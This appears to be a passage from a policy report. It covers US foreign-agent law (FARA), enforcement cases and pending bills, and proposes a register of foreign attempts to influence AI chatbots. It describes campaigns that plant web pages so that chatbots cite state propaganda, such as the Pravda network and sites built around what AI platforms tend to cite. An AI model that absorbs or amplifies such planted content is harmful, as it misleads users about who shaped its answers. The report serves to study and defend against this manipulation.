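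Naming the wrong client can also lead to charges. The consulting firm of Bijan Rafiekian, a business partner of Trump's former national security adviser Michael Flynn, registered late and listed a Dutch company as its only foreign principal. Prosecutors said Turkish officials had approved the project's budget and received regular updates. A jury convicted Rafiekian in 2019, but the trial judge overturned the verdict. An appeals court sided with the jury, and the department dropped the charges in 2023. Clock Tower X also names a foreign company, Havas, as its principal in its exhibit, but its labels name the State of Israel, so prosecutors would struggle to show that it was hiding the government's role.

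The department's civil powers are much weaker. It can't impose fines under FARA, although Caplin & Drysdale notes that it once obtained a payment in a settlement. It can inspect the books of registered agents. If somebody hasn't registered, the FARA Unit can send a letter asking about the work, but it has no general civil power to demand the contract. A grand jury can subpoena the contract, but only in a criminal investigation.

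This is a serious obstacle to enforcing FARA against anonymous websites. The unit has nobody to write to about a site like those VisionHeight found before the 2026 midterms, and it can't use FARA's civil powers to make the site's web host reveal who pays for it.

When the unit does know whom to contact, its letters usually work. If it concludes that someone must register, it can send a determination letter. FARA.us' *FARA Enforcement Update 2025* identifies what appears to be the only such letter that led to neither a registration nor a lawsuit. The letter gave AJ+, an affiliate of the Qatar-based broadcaster Al Jazeera, 30 days to register. AJ+ never did, and Republican members of Congress unsuccessfully pressed the Biden administration to act.

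Civil lawsuits under FARA are rare. In 2019, a court in Florida ruled that the radio company RM Broadcasting had to register, the first ruling in a civil FARA case since 1991. According to FARA.us' *DOJ Wins First FARA Case Since 1991*, the Justice Department had told the company to register for distributing the Russian state channel Sputnik, and the company sued for a ruling that it didn't have to.

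### *Attorney General v. Wynn* and short contracts

In May 2022, the department filed its first civil suit under FARA since 1991, against the casino magnate Stephen Wynn. The department alleged that Wynn had worked with Chinese officials from June to August 2017 to protect his business in Macau, according to FARA.us' *Wynn FARA Case Dismissed*. It had told him three times to register, and it sued almost five years after the alleged work ended.

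A federal judge dismissed the case, and the appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed in 2024. Jenner & Block's *DC Circuit Upholds Bar on Retroactive Registration for Former Foreign Agents* explains that the court relied on FARA's text and on its own earlier decision in *United States v. McGoff*. In *McGoff*, a criminal case, the court had held that the five-year limit for bringing charges runs from the agent's last act for the foreign principal, because the duty to register ends when the agent stops acting for the principal. In *Wynn* it applied the same reasoning to injunctions, concluding that a former agent has no remaining duty for a court to enforce.

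The decision makes it easy to avoid disclosure on a short publishing contract. Piro's second work order for Israel covered only two months, and the Hanover Institute published its 124 reports in nine days. Piro registered, but if another firm did the same work without registering, someone would first have to notice the pages and trace them to the firm. The FARA Unit would then have to write to the firm, consider its reply and give it time to register. If the firm finished the contract in the meantime, a court following *Wynn* could no longer order it to register, although chatbots could keep citing its pages.

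Short engagements are not unusual. The U.S. Department of Justice's list of ended registrations includes a law firm that was registered for 24 days in 2026 and an advocacy group whose registration began and ended on the same day.

The department would still have some options. If the firm kept hosting or updating the pages at the ministry's request, it would arguably still be the ministry's agent, but *Wynn* didn't involve a website. The department might also be able to sue outside Washington, where *Wynn* isn't binding, though Saul Ewing expects it to influence courts there.

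A criminal case can also produce the late disclosure that *Wynn* rules out in a civil case. Dale Bendler, a CIA contractor who secretly lobbied for foreign clients, agreed to file under FARA as part of a 2025 guilty plea. But prosecutors can bargain for such disclosure only if they can credibly threaten a conviction, which requires evidence of willfulness.

### The Bondi memorandum

On February 5, 2025, her first day as attorney general, Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under FARA and Section 951 only for conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors." She told the FARA Unit to focus on civil enforcement, regulations and public guidance.

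Bondi thus directed the department toward civil enforcement the year after *Wynn* had weakened it. A firm that secretly published web pages for a foreign ministry had little reason to fear prosecution, because its work did not resemble traditional espionage, and little reason to fear a civil suit if it finished the job quickly.

In the same set of orders, Bondi closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, writing that she wanted to free resources for more urgent work and prevent "abuses of prosecutorial discretion". According to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025*, the FBI's counterintelligence agents mostly pursued people who stole secrets until the FBI created the task force in response to Russia's activities in the 2016 election. The task force investigated attempts to influence policy and public opinion, and it supplied many of the criminal cases that followed. Planted web pages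 would have been a natural subject for it.

On September 25, 2025, President Trump partly changed direction with a memorandum on political violence. It told the FBI-led Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate possible FARA violations by nongovernmental organizations, Americans living abroad and Americans with close foreign ties. The memorandum concerns people who fund or support domestic terrorism, so it doesn't revive the old task force's work on propaganda. The memorandum had produced no FARA prosecutions when the law firm Saul Ewing reviewed the record in May 2026.

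Most criminal cases from before Bondi's order continued, with very different results:

| Defendant | Alleged foreign client | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pras Michel, musician | Chinese government and the Malaysian financier Jho Low | Convicted in 2023; sentenced to 14 years in November 2025 |
| Linda Sun, aide to two New York governors | Chinese government | Mistrial in December 2025; new trial set for January 2027 |
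| David Rivera, former congressman | Subsidiary of Venezuela's state oil company | Convicted in May 2026 |
| Henry Cuellar, congressman | Azerbaijan and a Mexican bank | Foreign-agent charges dropped in August 2025; pardoned that December |
| Sue Mi Terry, former CIA analyst | South Korean government | Prosecution deferred in autumn 2026 |

Prosecutors cited the Bondi memorandum when they asked the judge to drop the foreign-agent charges against Cuellar. Yet the department took Rivera's case through a five-week trial, although it involved lobbying, which isn't traditional espionage either. His consulting firm had a $50 million contract to improve relations between Washington and Caracas, and prosecutors said he and an associate used coded messages to hide the work. At Michel's sentencing, his lawyer argued that the government would no longer bring such a FARA case, but the prosecutor disagreed.

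Mayer Brown suggests that prosecutors care less about whether conduct resembles espionage than whether it served a foreign government, especially an adversary, and whether a government employee acted in secret. The later cases mostly fit. The prosecutions that survived involved China and Venezuela, while those the Justice Department dropped or deferred involved Azerbaijan and South Korea. But the sample is small and includes at least one exception. Trump pardoned Michael McMahon, a former police sergeant convicted of helping China pursue a man in the United States.

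If Mayer Brown is right, firms that publish for an American ally face little criminal risk even when they don't register. The Justice Department has rejected that idea in court. When Terry argued that prosecutors had singled her out for working on behalf of a close ally, they replied that FARA applies to every undisclosed principal. FARA.us reports that they deferred her prosecution two weeks before jury selection.

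Terry's case is relevant to planted pages because it partly concerned published writing. Prosecutors alleged that she wrote articles for American and South Korean newspapers using views and phrases that South Korea's government supplied, according to Mayer Brown (2024). They also said she received luxury handbags, expensive meals and money for her think tank. A trial might have clarified when a writer who agrees with a government becomes its agent, but the deferral leaves that question open.

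Sun's case is the best comparison for an AI company employee who secretly adjusts a model's answers. Prosecutors said she discouraged Governor Andrew Cuomo from mentioning China's treatment of Uyghurs in a New Year video and had press releases edited to remove wording that called Taiwan a country. Her lawyers replied that her job was to work with Chinese Americans and keep the governors away from contentious subjects. An engineer who softened a chatbot's answers about Taiwan could offer a similar defense.

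The jurors couldn't agree on any of the charges against Sun, even though they also heard evidence of over $1 million in kickbacks and bribes. A case about a few changed words would be much harder to win without evidence of payments.

### A new attorney general

Todd Blanche was acting attorney general by June 2026 and took office permanently that August. The plan to finish the FARA rules appeared within a week, and Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) describes that timing as a possible sign of a change in the Justice Department's attitude.

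The record under Blanche is mixed so far. The department has kept issuing guidance. It released 12 new advisory opinions that autumn and told half of the requesters that they had to register. It also deferred Terry's prosecution, and its newest foreign-agent indictments are much closer to Bondi's idea of espionage.

In November prosecutors charged a Russian national, Igor D'iu, over an alleged scheme to watch and gather information on a Silicon Valley technology and defense company. The charges in the Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) include stalking, identification fraud and acting as an agent without notice. The department's *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026) reports that on December 1 a grand jury charged a Chinese citizen with being an unregistered agent and making false statements.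 Border officers had encountered her at Detroit's airport. Neither announcement mentions planted pages or attempts to change a model's answers.

### When the defendants are abroad

In September 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged two employees of RT, Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva, with conspiring to violate FARA and to launder money. They alleged that the pair had secretly sent almost $10 million to a Tennessee company, which journalists identified as Tenet Media. The company published videos by popular American commentators, several of whom said they hadn't known where the money came from.

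Both defendants are Russian nationals and were at large when prosecutors charged them. Russia doesn't extradite its citizens, so a trial is unlikely unless one of them travels to a country that will extradite them.

The charges still led YouTube to remove Tenet's channel within days, because prosecutors had given it a detailed account of who was paying. An indictment can give similar information to an AI developer deciding whether to block a site. Preparing one takes far more work than issuing an Australian transparency notice, though, because prosecutors need evidence of a crime by particular people.

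Prosecutors had that evidence partly because Tenet was an American company that received traceable bank transfers. Case B, the network modeled on Pravda, has no American company or staff. Prosecutors would have to identify individual operators in Russia and defend the Justice Department's untested view that FARA covers websites published from abroad.

Seizing web addresses is a faster remedy. On the day prosecutors announced the RT charges, the department announced that it was seizing 32 domains used by Doppelganger, another Russian operation, which imitated the websites of real news organizations. The department relied on money laundering and trademark law instead of FARA. This approach works only when an American company controls the domain, and even then the operators can move to a new address. Copies of the sites also remain in web archives that developers use for training data. The Pravda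 sites mostly publish under their own names, so the trademark argument would be weaker against them.

### The September 2026 warning

On September 16, 2026, the Justice Department issued a press release about the liability of unregistered foreign agents. The law firm Wiley excerpted it the same day in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*. The department acknowledged the First Amendment's protections and cited FARA and Section 951 as its legal basis. It described these laws as a way to stop foreign governments from using undisclosed agents or secret funding to "illegally influence public debate, suborn sedition, or interfere with official proceedings." It said both citizens and foreigners can be prosecuted.

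*Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026) quotes a much broader warning of criminal liability for people who "further the propaganda or other goals of a foreign power," including in "any public activity" and "public demonstrations".

Both laws apply only to people acting as agents, so advancing a foreign government's goals is not in itself a crime under either. Americans who want the same outcome as a foreign government but have no contact with it have nothing to register. A press release can't change the law, but readers who see only its broad phrases might reasonably think that they could be arrested for marching for a cause China favors.

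Klippenstein, an independent journalist, infers that the department was targeting critics of AI. He points to posts from two days earlier, September 14, in which President Trump blamed opposition to AI and data centers on a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. Trump also warned "Treasonists" and "Traitors" to beware.

The timing makes the inference plausible, but Klippenstein acknowledges that the department didn't identify any particular protests. Others read the document differently. The activist group Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement, in *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026), describes it as an attempt to silence opponents of the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba. Wiley treated it as a reminder to clients that enforcement might increase. The announcement was unusual enough that two national security lawyers, Aaron and Hickey, devoted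 a podcast to the reasons for it, *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* (2026).

Members of Congress had already asked for FARA investigations connected with AI policy. In June 2026 Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Blanche alleging that a network of foreign actors led by the Chinese Communist Party was trying to turn Americans against data centers. His main example was Neville Roy Singham, an American technology entrepreneur in Shanghai who funds left-wing nonprofits in the United States. Cotton complained that nobody in the network had faced FARA charges and asked for a full investigation. Days earlier, leading Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee had asked the FBI director and the White House for a briefing on similar concerns.

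Singham is an American citizen, but a citizen who lives abroad can be a foreign principal under FARA. It would be harder to show that the nonprofits act at his request or under his direction. A group that already opposed data centers doesn't become an agent just because he likes its work. His money alone doesn't prove Cotton's further claim that the Chinese government is the "ultimate paymaster".

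Earlier, in November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz asked Attorney General Merrick Garland whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organization, had to register because of its involvement in American AI policy. Cruz objected to European influence over AI regulation, while Cotton suspected foreign money behind opposition to data centers.

Both senators' requests were about attempts to change laws or public opinion about AI, not attempts to change what an AI model says. An investigation into data center protests would not reveal who pays for pages that chatbots cite, and it could use up the FARA Unit's limited time.

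In December 2025, 26 Republican state attorneys general made a similar request outside AI policy, asking the Justice Department to investigate two climate nonprofits for possible FARA violations. In 1951 prosecutors brought a FARA case against W.E.B. Du Bois and other leaders of the Peace Information Center, which campaigned against nuclear weapons. The judge acquitted them because the government hadn't shown that they were acting for a foreign principal. In a case against opponents of data centers, prosecutors would also have to prove that the defendants were acting for a foreign principal.

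### Bills before Congress

Several bills would change FARA or the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA). By mid-2026 none had become law.

| Bill | Main change | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Agents Transparency Act | The attorney general could order people to register after their work as agents had ended | In committee |
| PAID OFF Act | Agents of entities linked to countries of concern would lose certain exemptions | Approved by a Senate committee in June 2026 |
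| FRONT Act | Some nonprofits would have to register if at least half their funding came from countries of concern | In committee |
| Disclosing Foreign Influence in Lobbying Act | Lobbyists would have to name any foreign government or party that helped direct their work | Passed the Senate in December 2025 |
| Lobbying Disclosure Improvement Act | Lobbyists would have to state whether they were using the LDA exemption from FARA | Passed the Senate in December 2025 |

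The Foreign Agents Transparency Act would do the most to address short publishing contracts. It would reverse the effect of *Wynn* by making the duty to register continue after the work ends. A firm that published 100 pages for a foreign ministry in a month could no longer avoid a civil order by finishing quickly. The disclosure might still come long after chatbots had repeated the pages, but researchers and AI developers could use it to decide how to treat the firm's other sites. The bill's supporters include Republican Chuck Grassley and Democrat Elizabeth Warren.

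The PAID OFF Act would most affect commercial clients. Senator Cornyn's office says agents of governments and commercial entities from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba would have to register, even if they now qualify for a commercial, domestic-interest or lobbying exemption. In case D, an American firm tries to get chatbots to give favorable answers about a foreign carmaker. If China's government controlled the carmaker, the firm would have to register even if all the pages were about cars. The change would expire after five years. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee advanced the *PAID OFF Act of 2025* (2025) without amendments.

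The FRONT Act covers certain civic groups, trade associations and similar nonprofits, but not ordinary charities. It fits the concerns in Cotton's letter better than it fits the problem of planted pages. A covered nonprofit could have to register because of its funding, without proof that a foreign principal asked it to do anything.

The two bills that passed the Senate would improve the lobbying register but reveal little about attempts to influence chatbots, since a firm that only publishes web pages doesn't file under the LDA. They could help when a lobbyist for a foreign company also arranges such pages, because the public would learn whether a government was involved or whether the lobbyist was avoiding FARA. *Congressional Spotlight on FARA*, another Wiley alert, calls the Lobbying Disclosure Improvement Act a notable exception among FARA bills, most of which have made little progress.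 The Act was still in the House Judiciary Committee in May 2026, according to Saul Ewing.

None of the five would fix the department's inability to fine violators or demand documents in a civil investigation. An earlier proposal by Grassley, the Foreign Agents Disclosure and Registration Enhancement Act, would have let the department issue civil investigative demands, which are orders to produce documents or answer questions before any lawsuit. That power would be more useful against anonymous websites than retroactive registration, because investigators have to find out who is behind a site before they can ask anyone to register.

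Some states have introduced their own civil fines. Nebraska requires agents of principals from "adversary" nations to register, with penalties of up to $50,000. Arkansas has a similar rule for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with much smaller fines, and lets anyone file a complaint. A freelancer in Omaha who edited pages for a Russian network could therefore face a state fine that the federal government has no power to impose. Texas regulates direct contact with state officials, which wouldn't include publishing a website. None of these three states' laws covers Israel, so they wouldn't apply to Clock Tower X's current work.

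## How a register of attempts to influence models could work

An influence register would be a public record of attempts to change how AI models behave. None exists, and nobody seems to have published a complete design for one. The most detailed proposals deal with pressure from American officials. Others ask AI companies to be more open about government requests but don't specify what a company would file, when, or who would check it.

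An influence register would record attempts to influence AI models, while a model register records the models themselves. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports that under the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a House bill from March 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would decide what developers must disclose about how they train the largest models. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency* also calls for developers to publish the values they build into their models. Such disclosures might show that a chatbot uses one government's name for a disputed island, but not that the government had asked for it.

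A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office has sections titled "Foreign agent registration requirement" and "Public registry", but both are in a part of the bill about foreign companies that develop AI systems.

### Proposals so far

The most detailed plan is in the *JAWBONE Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Ron Wyden. Jawboning is informal pressure by officials on private companies to change what they publish. The bill would create a public log of what officials ask broadcasters, online platforms and AI providers to do. It would also let people sue federal agencies and employees for coercing these companies.

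As introduced, the bill would make each agency send its communications to a central portal at least every 120 days. A searchable website would summarize them and identify every request to change content, including requests to add, alter or remove information that an AI system generates. The White House science office would run the site and could redact sensitive details, but two committees of Congress would get the full record. Inspectors general would audit each agency's reporting at least every two years.

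The Senate Commerce Committee voted 18 to 10 in September 2026 to approve an amended version, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, tried to remove the portal and the references to AI providers but lost 15 to 13. She worried that an Energy Department employee could be sued for asking a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium.

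Cruz disagreed with that reading. The original text bans only coercion, so a request with no hint of a penalty would be legal, although the department would probably have to log it. Cantwell's example also shows that any complete register will contain requests most people would approve of, so an entry can't be treated as evidence of wrongdoing.

The idea predates its application to chatbots. Andrew Grossman and Kristin Shapiro argued in a Cato Institute brief that disclosure is the best answer to jawboning, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Toward a Jawboning Transparency Act* turned their proposal into model legal language. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, later published its own model bill, the *Social Media Administrative Reporting Transparency (SMART) Act* (2024), which would require the government to publish details of each contact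 within 72 hours. FIRE has since written that the bill would cover officials' communications with chatbot providers.

These bills all require the official's own government to do the reporting. Congress cannot require this of a foreign ministry, so a register of foreign requests has to get its information from somebody else.

The closest proposal for foreign requests comes from the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions. The board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026, calls on AI companies to disclose how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, from training until after release. It also recommends that companies tell users when informal government pressure has influenced an answer. These recommendations do not amount to a worked-out reporting system. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are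 stifling political speech* points out that the board issues binding recommendations only to Meta.

A register could collect information from the agents who try to influence models, the developers they approach, or people who detect the attempts.

### Questions on foreign-agent forms

The cheapest option is to add questions to the forms that FARA registrants already file. FARA lets the attorney general require other information relevant to the law's purposes, so the Justice Department could probably do this without a new law.

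When registering, an agent would state whether it prepares material for AI systems and whether it contacts AI developers about how their models behave. An agent that answers yes to either would also file a short schedule. For web pages, it would list the addresses, subjects, methods and cost. For contacts, it would name the company and state the exact change it asked for.

The agent would have to update the list of pages within 48 hours of publishing, the same deadline it already has for filing copies of its materials. The six-monthly statement would be too slow for a campaign as quick as the Hanover Institute's. The FARA Unit would check the answers and publish them as searchable data, which could also supply the machine-readable labels that search tools need.

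For case A, an entry could look like this:

- **Registrant:** Clock Tower X LLC
- **Foreign principal:** State of Israel, through Havas Media Germany
- **AI systems:** chatbots that search the web, including ChatGPT and Claude
- **Method:** websites designed around what a simulated AI platform tended to cite
- **Subjects:** the US-Israel alliance and Iran
- **Addresses:** Allyvia, Paxpoint and each of the firm's other sites for this client
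- **Cost:** the amount spent on the websites, separate from video and advertising
- **Developer contacts:** each one, or "none"

Most of this is already public, but readers have to assemble it from a 2025 contract, scattered PDFs and interviews with Parscale. The cost of the websites and the answer about developer contacts would be new. No current form includes a direct question about such contacts.

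Only people who register would answer these questions, so the answers would not cover the Pravda network or an ambassador who calls a developer himself. A firm willing to hide its client would also leave out its web pages.

### Reports by AI developers

An AI developer knows when someone has tried to influence its model, even if no agent reports the contact. A law could require developers to file a report when a foreign government or political party, or someone acting for one, asks them to change a model's answers. It could require the same for offers of training data, free testing or money connected to what the model says.

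The report should cover requests the company refused. It should also cover conditions in a sales contract if they affect people outside the customer's organization. A ministry that buys a chatbot for its staff can reasonably choose the chatbot's tone, but if the same contract affects what Americans read about the ministry's country, the developer should have to report it.

US law has long required something similar of exporters. American companies must tell the Commerce Department when they receive a request to support a foreign boycott that the United States opposes, such as the Arab League's boycott of Israel. They generally report each quarter and must include requests they refuse, whatever the value of the transaction. In 2023 the department fined Regal Beloit FZE, a foreign subsidiary of an American manufacturer, $283,500 for failing to report 84 requests.

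The boycott rules also show how reports can help other companies. The Commerce Department changed its form in 2023 to ask who made the request, and in March 2024 it began publishing a list of requesters. A company that sees a customer's name on the list knows to read the contract more carefully. A list of governments and consultants that ask for changes to models would help a small AI developer in much the same way.

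Boycott requests are easier to recognize, though, because they usually appear as a clause in a purchase order. A consultant who complains over lunch about a chatbot's account of a war may never mention a client. The developer would need to require its staff to ask any outsider who wants a model's answers changed whether they are acting for somebody else, and to record the reply so that any lie would at least be on file.

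Many colleges failed to report foreign money properly when nobody checked. Section 117 of the Higher Education Act has long required them to report gifts and contracts from a foreign source worth $250,000 or more in a year. In 2019 a Senate subcommittee found that almost 70% of the colleges that had received more than that from Hanban, the Chinese agency behind the Confucius Institutes, had not properly reported it. The Education Department opened investigations, and by October 2020 colleges had disclosed about $6.5 billion in foreign money that they had previously left out.

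Compliance improved once the department started investigating, although the law itself dated from 1986. AI developers would probably behave the same way.

A dollar threshold would work badly for AI, because an email costs nothing to send and a ministry's archive has no obvious price. An archive in a language with little available text might be worth more to a developer than a large cash gift. For data, a better rule would require disclosure of any collection that a government selected or supplied, except material the developer found on its own on the open web.

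The European Union already requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025, the requirement took effect on August 2, and the Commission could start imposing fines a year later. On the template, developers list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of text they took from each. Smaller companies can list fewer.

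Such a list might well include a network as prolific as Pravda but might omit a site with a few dozen pages. The summary wouldn't identify who paid for a site in either case. For licensed data, the developer uses the template to report whether it has agreements with rightsholders, but doesn't have to name the rightsholders. A developer could therefore train a model on data given by a ministry without the public learning which ministry gave it.

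Social media companies have the most experience with reporting government requests. Google began publishing figures on government requests to remove content in 2010, and the Oversight Board notes that Meta and X also publish such figures. Twitter, as X was then called, reported 43,387 legal demands to remove content from 196,878 accounts in the first half of 2021. Japan, Russia, Turkey, India and South Korea made 95% of the demands. Readers could see where the pressure came from even without the text of every demand.

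But the reports were voluntary. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company didn't publish another full report until September 2024. Voluntary reporting by AI developers could stop just as easily, for example when a company is trying to enter a country whose government would rather not be named in its reports.

A developer's entry could borrow from FIRE's model bill, which has eight items for each contact, including the text in question, the reason for the request and any working relationship between the two sides. A report on case C might read as follows, with invented details:

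- **Received:** March 3, by email to the developer's policy staff
- **From:** press attaché at the embassy of Country X
- **On behalf of:** the government of Country X
- **Request:** use only the government's name for a disputed territory
- **Reason given:** historical accuracy
- **Offered or threatened:** nothing
- **Other dealings:** talks about a contract to supply chatbots to schools
- **Response:** partly accepted; the model now gives both names
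- **Affects:** users worldwide, from April 10

The line about the schools contract might matter most. The developer has a commercial reason to agree even though nobody has threatened it, and a reader couldn't guess that reason from the email.

Someone would have to check these reports, and the FTC is a plausible candidate. In a policy statement quoted by PYMNTS, it warned that consumers have no reason to expect answers "distorted by undisclosed ideological objectives." A developer that secretly changed its model's answers for a foreign ministry might be deceiving its customers under existing law. The agency could also compare developers' reports with FARA filings. If a consultant's filing lists a meeting that the developer's report leaves out, the agency could ask them to explain the discrepancy.

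### A log of detected campaigns

Nobody behind case B will file anything, so a record of it has to come from people who find the pages. Developers already publish some information of this kind about a different problem, the misuse of their own models. In one case, Anthropic and OpenAI had each seen only part of an actor's work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how a report by Anthropic helped OpenAI connect an operation Anthropic had exposed with one OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

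A log of planted pages could work the same way. A researcher or developer would submit a group of sites, with evidence that one operator runs them all and is targeting AI systems. A second group would try to reproduce the findings. The sites' owner would have a chance to respond before the log published the addresses, the evidence and the degree of confidence. Later corrections would stay visible.

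For the Pravda network, the entry could say:

- **Sites:** 97 in early 2025, with dates for later additions
- **First exposed:** February 2024, by the French agency VIGINUM
- **Content:** copied from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers
- **Possible routes:** retrieval and training data
- **Seen in answers:** links in 34 of 416 chatbot answers in April 2025, mostly from Copilot
- **Seen in web archives:** about 40,000 English articles in Common Crawl by November 2025
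- **Confidence:** high that the sites are one network; moderate that chatbots are an intended audience

Any of three groups could run the register. A developer can see which pages its chatbot retrieved, but it has little incentive to advertise its own failures. A government agency could use intelligence that nobody else has, but it might be slow to list an ally, and the public would have trouble telling whether a country was missing because it had behaved well.

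An independent research group looks like the best choice to run the register, if developers give it data on which sites their chatbots cite. Outside researchers can ask chatbots questions and read the links, but they rarely know how many real users saw a page. Developers can count those users.

In April, EU official Chiara Zannini urged developers to work together to identify attempts to manipulate their models (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Cooperate to detect ‘LLM grooming,’ EU official tells AI companies*). *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes a center at the US Department of Homeland Security where leading developers and national security agencies would share intelligence on threats. The center could make detection much better, but the shared information wouldn't automatically reach chatbot users. Someone would still need to decide what to release in a public log.

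The three designs would catch different cases:

| Case | Agent forms | Developer reports | Campaign log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: US firm paid by a government | Yes, if it registers | Only if it contacts a developer | Yes, if someone finds the pages |
| B: network run from abroad | No | No | Yes |
| C: embassy approaches a developer | No | Yes | No |
| C: hired consultant approaches a developer | Yes, if registered | Yes, if the developer knows or asks about the client | No |

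Developer reports would add the most, because case C is the hardest for the public to learn about. Even without a special register, journalists reported on Clock Tower X's chatbot work and VIGINUM exposed the Pravda network. None of the designs would reveal an employee who secretly works for a foreign government unless a colleague or investigator caught them first.

### Deciding what counts as an attempt

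A model can reflect a government's preferences without anybody trying to influence it. The Oversight Board asked ten commercial models for political flyers and poems, using an internet address in Australia. The models refused 14% of requests to criticize governments and leaders in countries that allow such criticism, and 34% in countries that restrict it. The board couldn't determine why. Possible causes include slanted training data, a company's caution about legal risk, and a deliberate restriction.

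According to *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026), Waight and colleagues found an effect of Chinese state media that was also unintentional, as far as they could tell, although they expected deliberate attempts in future. A register that included every cause of a slanted answer would have to list most of the Chinese press.

Registering conduct makes more sense than registering effects. Contact with a developer is easy to define, since somebody asked a company for a change. For web pages, the evidence has to show both a foreign client and a plan to reach people through AI systems. The contract may state the plan, as Clock Tower X's did. Without a contract, the evidence would have to come from the pages themselves, such as the repeated endorsements on VisionHeight's election sites.

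Writing a file for AI systems shouldn't be enough on its own to require registration, because shops, newspapers and universities all want chatbots to cite them. Having a foreign client shouldn't be enough either, because an embassy's ordinary visa page is meant for anyone who asks, including people who ask through a chatbot.

Factual corrections are harder to handle because a political request can be presented as one. An embassy that points out an error in its listed opening hours is helping everyone, but an embassy might also call it a correction when it asks for the word "occupied" to be removed. If developers could leave anything they considered a correction out of the register, they would probably leave out some of the most important requests. They could instead count every request and write full entries only for those about politics, history, borders, armed conflicts or public figures.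 An auditor could then check a sample of the rest.

### Volume and mistakes

Nobody has published how many requests AI developers get from foreign governments. Twitter's figures on government demands to delete particular posts suggest the number could become large, although those demands are easier to send than requests to change a model. Developers could group repeated requests from one government on one subject into a single entry. A log of planted pages should likewise have one entry for each campaign, since a page-by-page record of the Pravda network would contain millions of nearly identical lines.

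Some entries would need to be published faster than others. A quarterly report would usually be soon enough for an embassy's request. But a false story about a candidate can reach chatbot users overnight, so a campaign log would need provisional entries within hours, with a warning that nobody has yet confirmed who is responsible.

Entries made quickly will sometimes be wrong. A domestic group might imitate a foreign operation, or a government might build clumsy sites that appear to come from its rival. Researchers can also know that 40 sites have one operator without knowing who it is, as with the local election sites that VisionHeight found. The log should record the operator, the payer and the intended audience separately, and leave a field blank when there isn't enough evidence to fill it.

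An error in the log could affect a model even after it is corrected. If a developer excludes a wrongly listed publisher before training a model, correcting the log later won't put the publisher's articles back into that model. *Position* (2026), which proposes labels for commercial influence in chatbots' answers, has a sensible approach to the risk of error. It would rely on clear signals such as sponsorship tags in a page's code, test the labels on known examples and set the threshold to avoid false alarms. It would also tell users that a commercial connection doesn't make a claim incorrect.

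The same approach would miss many covert campaigns, which don't tag themselves as sponsored. But missing some is better than publicly accusing innocent publishers of working for a foreign government.

### Secrets, and lessons for manipulators

Developers will object that reports could reveal how they build their models. Representative Don Beyer, who sponsors the House transparency bill, told Bloomberg Government that he didn't want companies "giving away their secret sauce". An influence register requires much less information than that bill does. An entry can record that a ministry asked for a new name and the company agreed, without disclosing the training examples that produced the change.

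Data deals are more sensitive, because a competitor could learn where a developer gets scarce text. The public entry could omit the price and technical details but give the government's name, the language and the general content, and say whether the data was free. A regulator could keep the contract on file. If the government chose the contents, its name should never count as a trade secret, because users need to know who chose them.

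A foreign government may also forbid disclosure. India's rules on blocking online content, for instance, require confidentiality about the government's requests. A developer with staff in such a country could put them at risk by publishing a full entry. It could instead report the details privately to the regulator and publish only the country, the month and the broad subject. The regulator would have to approve each exception, because developers would otherwise publish only the minimum for every difficult request.

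A campaign log has a different problem with secrecy, since manipulators will read it. OpenAI found that some persistent actors seemed to have changed their behavior to hide signs of their activity. An entry that explains which layout got a chatbot to cite a page would save the next operation weeks of testing. Contractors could also use the log as advertising by showing clients proof that ChatGPT had cited their work.

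The sites' addresses should be public immediately, because developers and readers can act on them. The log can leave out the test questions, detection methods and details of successful pages. But results that nobody can check are hard to trust, and Alyukov and colleagues made this complaint about NewsGuard, which withheld its full set of prompts. One compromise is to share everything with qualified researchers immediately and publish it after the tested models are retired.

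### Open models and foreign developers

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a government can retrain a copy to give the government's account of a war and put it online without the developer's cooperation. The developer receives no request, so it has nothing to report. If a hired American firm did the work to influence the American public, it might have to register under FARA. A campaign log could list the altered model much as it lists a website.

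Reporting is also more complicated when one company hosts another's model. The Oversight Board accessed the models it tested, including DeepSeek's, through Google's and Microsoft's commercial services. A reporting law could require an American host to disclose changes that governments asked it to make, but the host might not know what a Chinese developer had agreed to before releasing the model.

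Congress could require foreign developers to report as a condition of selling in the United States. A company in Beijing or Abu Dhabi would then have to disclose requests from its own government, which may be both the most important and the hardest for it to discuss freely. Readers would therefore learn almost nothing from an empty report. Regular tests of the model's answers would be more useful, although they can't show whether a slant came from a government's request or from the training data.

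A register limited to American developers would still cover many of the chatbots that Americans use. It shouldn't present a company with ten reported requests as worse than one with none, because the second company may be unable or unwilling to report.

### Why publishing might change little

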